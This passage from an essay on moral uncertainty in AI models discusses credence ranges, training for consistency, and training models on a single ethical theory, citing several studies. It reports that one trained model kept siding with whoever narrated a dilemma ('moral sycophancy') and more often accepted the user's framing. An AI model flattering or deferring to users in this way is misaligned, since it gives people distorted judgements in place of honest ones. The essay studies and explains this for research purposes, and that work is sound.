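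The drawback of using a range of credences is that it leaves some disputed cases undecided. If the thresholds are evenly spread, a range 0.1 wide leaves a tenth of those cases undecided, and a range 0.4 wide leaves two-fifths. A range from 0 to 1 would leave the model undecided on every question where the theories disagree.

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) gives an idea of how many cases such a policy would leave undecided, although its models judged the quality of arguments, not moral cases. Each model compared 15,000 pairs of arguments in both orders. A pair counted as undecided if the model judged it a tie or changed its preference when the order changed. A small Gemma model left 33.5% of the pairs undecided and a larger one 10.7%. On the pairs they did decide, the two models agreed with human raters at similar rates, 78.5% and 80.4%.

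Much of the small model's inconsistency can't be explained by the difficulty of the cases. On the pairs where people's ratings of the two arguments differed most, it reversed its judgment 22.7% of the time, compared with 2.6% for the larger model. If credences behave similarly, models will need to abstain less often as they improve.

How the model can handle an undecided case depends on who else is there. At the bedside, it can explain that the answer depends on how much honesty matters compared with comfort, and leave the decision to the family and the doctor. This is the human involvement Boddington and colleagues had in mind. A robot in a burning building can't do that, and doing nothing also has consequences. Sometimes a better option removes the difficulty. Dwelling on comforting truths comes out best at every credence from 0.55 to 0.65, so the model can recommend it without deciding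 between the lie and the blunt truth.

Ranges can respond to arguments. If an argument doubles the odds on utilitarianism, Bayes' rule moves the ends of the range from 0.55 and 0.65 to about 0.71 and 0.79, and the model can now recommend the lie. But a very wide range responds poorly, and a range from 0 to 1 doesn't respond at all, because no evidence can move an end at exactly 0 or 1. A developer who widens the range to guard against paraphrases also makes the model harder to persuade.

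### Training for consistency

*Consistency Is Not Validity* is mainly about training, and it shows how a model can become steadier in one respect without improving at moral judgement. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether teaching a model to argue well would improve its moral judgement. They took 156 dilemmas from four novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Crime and Punishment*, and used a logic program to check that nobody could fulfil both conflicting duties. The model had to argue each dilemma from five perspectives: Kantian deontology, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, care ethics and social contract theory.

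For each combination, the small Gemma model wrote eight answers and then judged all 28 pairs in both orders. If its choice changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. Training rewarded the answers that won but didn't directly reward giving the same moral verdict twice, so any gain in steadiness was a by-product.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues then tested the model on material it had not trained on. The table's first row uses the 680 ambiguous scenarios from Scherrer and colleagues, the next three use 1,391 posts from people seeking everyday advice, and the last uses fables.

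| Result | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice was indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sided with the narrator whichever party told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picked the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The order of the options now mattered less than half as much, and the model gave much more direct advice. But it was almost as likely as before to side with whoever was telling the story, a habit called moral sycophancy in the study. It also accepted the user's framing more often, according to its own assessment of its replies. A larger Gemma model that assessed the same replies found a rise from 54.3% to 58.6%. The two models' estimates of how common the problem is differ widely, so only the direction of the change is informative.

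De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest a plausible explanation. A model rewarded for firm conclusions needs premises for them, and the easiest to find are those the user has just supplied. During training, the model's answers used more words such as "must" and "should", and fewer such as "because" and "although". This happened whichever theory the model was arguing from, so the training changed how it wrote more than its ethical outlook.

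The gain in steadiness was also limited to the rewarded task. When the trained model compared other people's arguments, its preference changed with their order in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9%. Putting four well-chosen worked examples in the untrained model's prompt worked better than training on some measures. Only 2.1% of verdicts changed with the order, and moral sycophancy fell to 26.8%. But acceptance of the user's framing rose to 29.0%, and the model declared 32 of 587 easy scenarios impossible to resolve, up from 5.

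The study used one small model and ran each version of the training once, although the pattern recurred in two variants of the method. It didn't measure credences, but its result matters to anyone who does, because a model can become less sensitive to one part of its context while becoming more sensitive to another. A model might state 0.65 for utilitarianism regardless of where the theory appears in a list, yet raise that figure to 0.8 for a user who describes every problem in terms of outcomes. A tester who varied only the list order would wrongly conclude that the model's credences were steady.

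Developers can also train for consistency directly, by rewarding a model for giving the same answer to a question and its paraphrase. The closest parallel in factual reasoning is encouraging. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues found that their training often made small models more coherent, even with unfamiliar phrasings. But a model trained this way on credences in ethical theories could earn full reward by always stating 0.65, even after an excellent argument for deontology.

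To prevent that, the training examples would have to include arguments that ought to change the credence as well as paraphrases that ought not to. Someone would then have to decide how much each argument should count, and philosophers don't agree about that. But a model could learn to satisfy three requirements without anyone telling it how strong the arguments are: two arguments should lead to the same credence in either order, an argument and its paraphrase should have the same effect, and repeating an argument should add nothing.

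### Training on one ethical theory

A more drastic remedy is to give up the mixture and train the model to hold a single theory. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* tests how far such training spreads. The experiment started with a small Mistral model that complied with almost any request, including harmful ones. It used four "constitutions" of ten articles each. One was consequentialist, one was deontological, one was based on virtue ethics, and the fourth required the model to serve human ends without setting its own.

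A larger model criticised and rewrote the small model's harmful replies according to one of the constitutions, and the small model then trained on the rewritten replies. In the consequentialist reply to a question about how to ruin a co-worker's reputation, for example, the objection is that everyone's well-being would suffer. Helping with such a request would be wrong under any of the theories. The replies therefore differed mostly in their reasons for refusing, and the model had to learn an ethical outlook from those reasons.

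The researchers then tested whether the trained models agreed with various statements about ethics, which were unlike anything in the training. "Broad" training covered many kinds of harmful request, and "narrow" training covered either harassment or illegal acts. Each figure is the percentage of a theory's typical statements that the model agreed with.

| Training | Utilitarian statements | Deontological statements | Virtue-ethical statements |
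|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 63 | 93 |
| Consequentialist, broad | 82 | 13 | 72 |
| Consequentialist, harassment only | 84 | 32 | 76 |
| Consequentialist, illegal acts only | 75 | 56 | 86 |
| Deontological, broad | 16 | 63 | 80 |
| Deontological, harassment only | 35 | 96 | 89 |
| Deontological, illegal acts only | 60 | 94 | 96 |

Before training, the model agreed with most utilitarian statements and most deontological ones, although the two theories conflict. After broad consequentialist training, its agreement was 82% for utilitarian statements and 13% for deontological ones. Giving consequentialist reasons for refusing to help with harassment seems to have taught the model something quite general about consequences.

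Deontological training generalized less predictably. The narrow versions raised agreement with deontology to 94% or more, but the broad version left it at 63% and cut agreement with utilitarianism to 16%. It isn't clear why more varied examples would produce less agreement with the theory being taught, and with only one model for each kind of training, the difference may not be reliable. Training on virtue ethics barely changed agreement with it, which was already at 93%. Broad training on the fourth constitution mostly taught the model to hedge, and its agreement with every theory fell.

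These results show that a developer can shift a model's outlook a long way with only 1,000 examples, half of them ordinary helpful answers. The new outlook may not be steady, though, because the experiment did not compare paraphrases or test whether a persona would undo the training. Each constitution also leaves room for more than one view. The consequentialist one allows the model to count total welfare, average welfare or welfare with extra weight for the worst off, and the deontological one allows exceptions in a catastrophe. A prompt could still affect which version the model applies.

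The study warns that combining the safest examples from each theory, such as virtue-ethical replies about cybercrime and deontological ones about misinformation, could produce an "ethical Frankenstein", with several half-formed outlooks competing to control what the model does in new situations. This matters for moral uncertainty because training on 65% utilitarian examples and 35% deontological ones might similarly make a model utilitarian about some subjects and deontological about others, rather than give it credences of 0.65 and 0.35. Credences are supposed to remove this kind of inconsistency.

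Committing to one theory avoids this, but it ignores the reasons for moral uncertainty. Peter Eckersley, then research director at the Partnership on AI, argued in MIT Technology Review's *Giving algorithms a sense of uncertainty could make them more ethical* that when the stakes are high, it is often inappropriate, and perhaps dangerous, to give a machine a single objective that tries to capture people's ethics. People want several things that they can't all have at once. A model committed to utilitarianism also could no longer hedge.

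A model that was nearly certain of an ethical theory would also be hard to persuade with good arguments. An argument that divides the odds on utilitarianism by three lowers a credence of 0.65 to 0.38, but it lowers a credence of 0.99 only to 0.97 and leaves a credence of 1 unchanged. Near-certainty keeps the credence far from most of the thresholds at which a verdict would change, so neither a paraphrase nor a good argument is likely to change the verdict. A developer who tested such a model only with paraphrases would find its verdicts stable without learning that good arguments rarely change them either.
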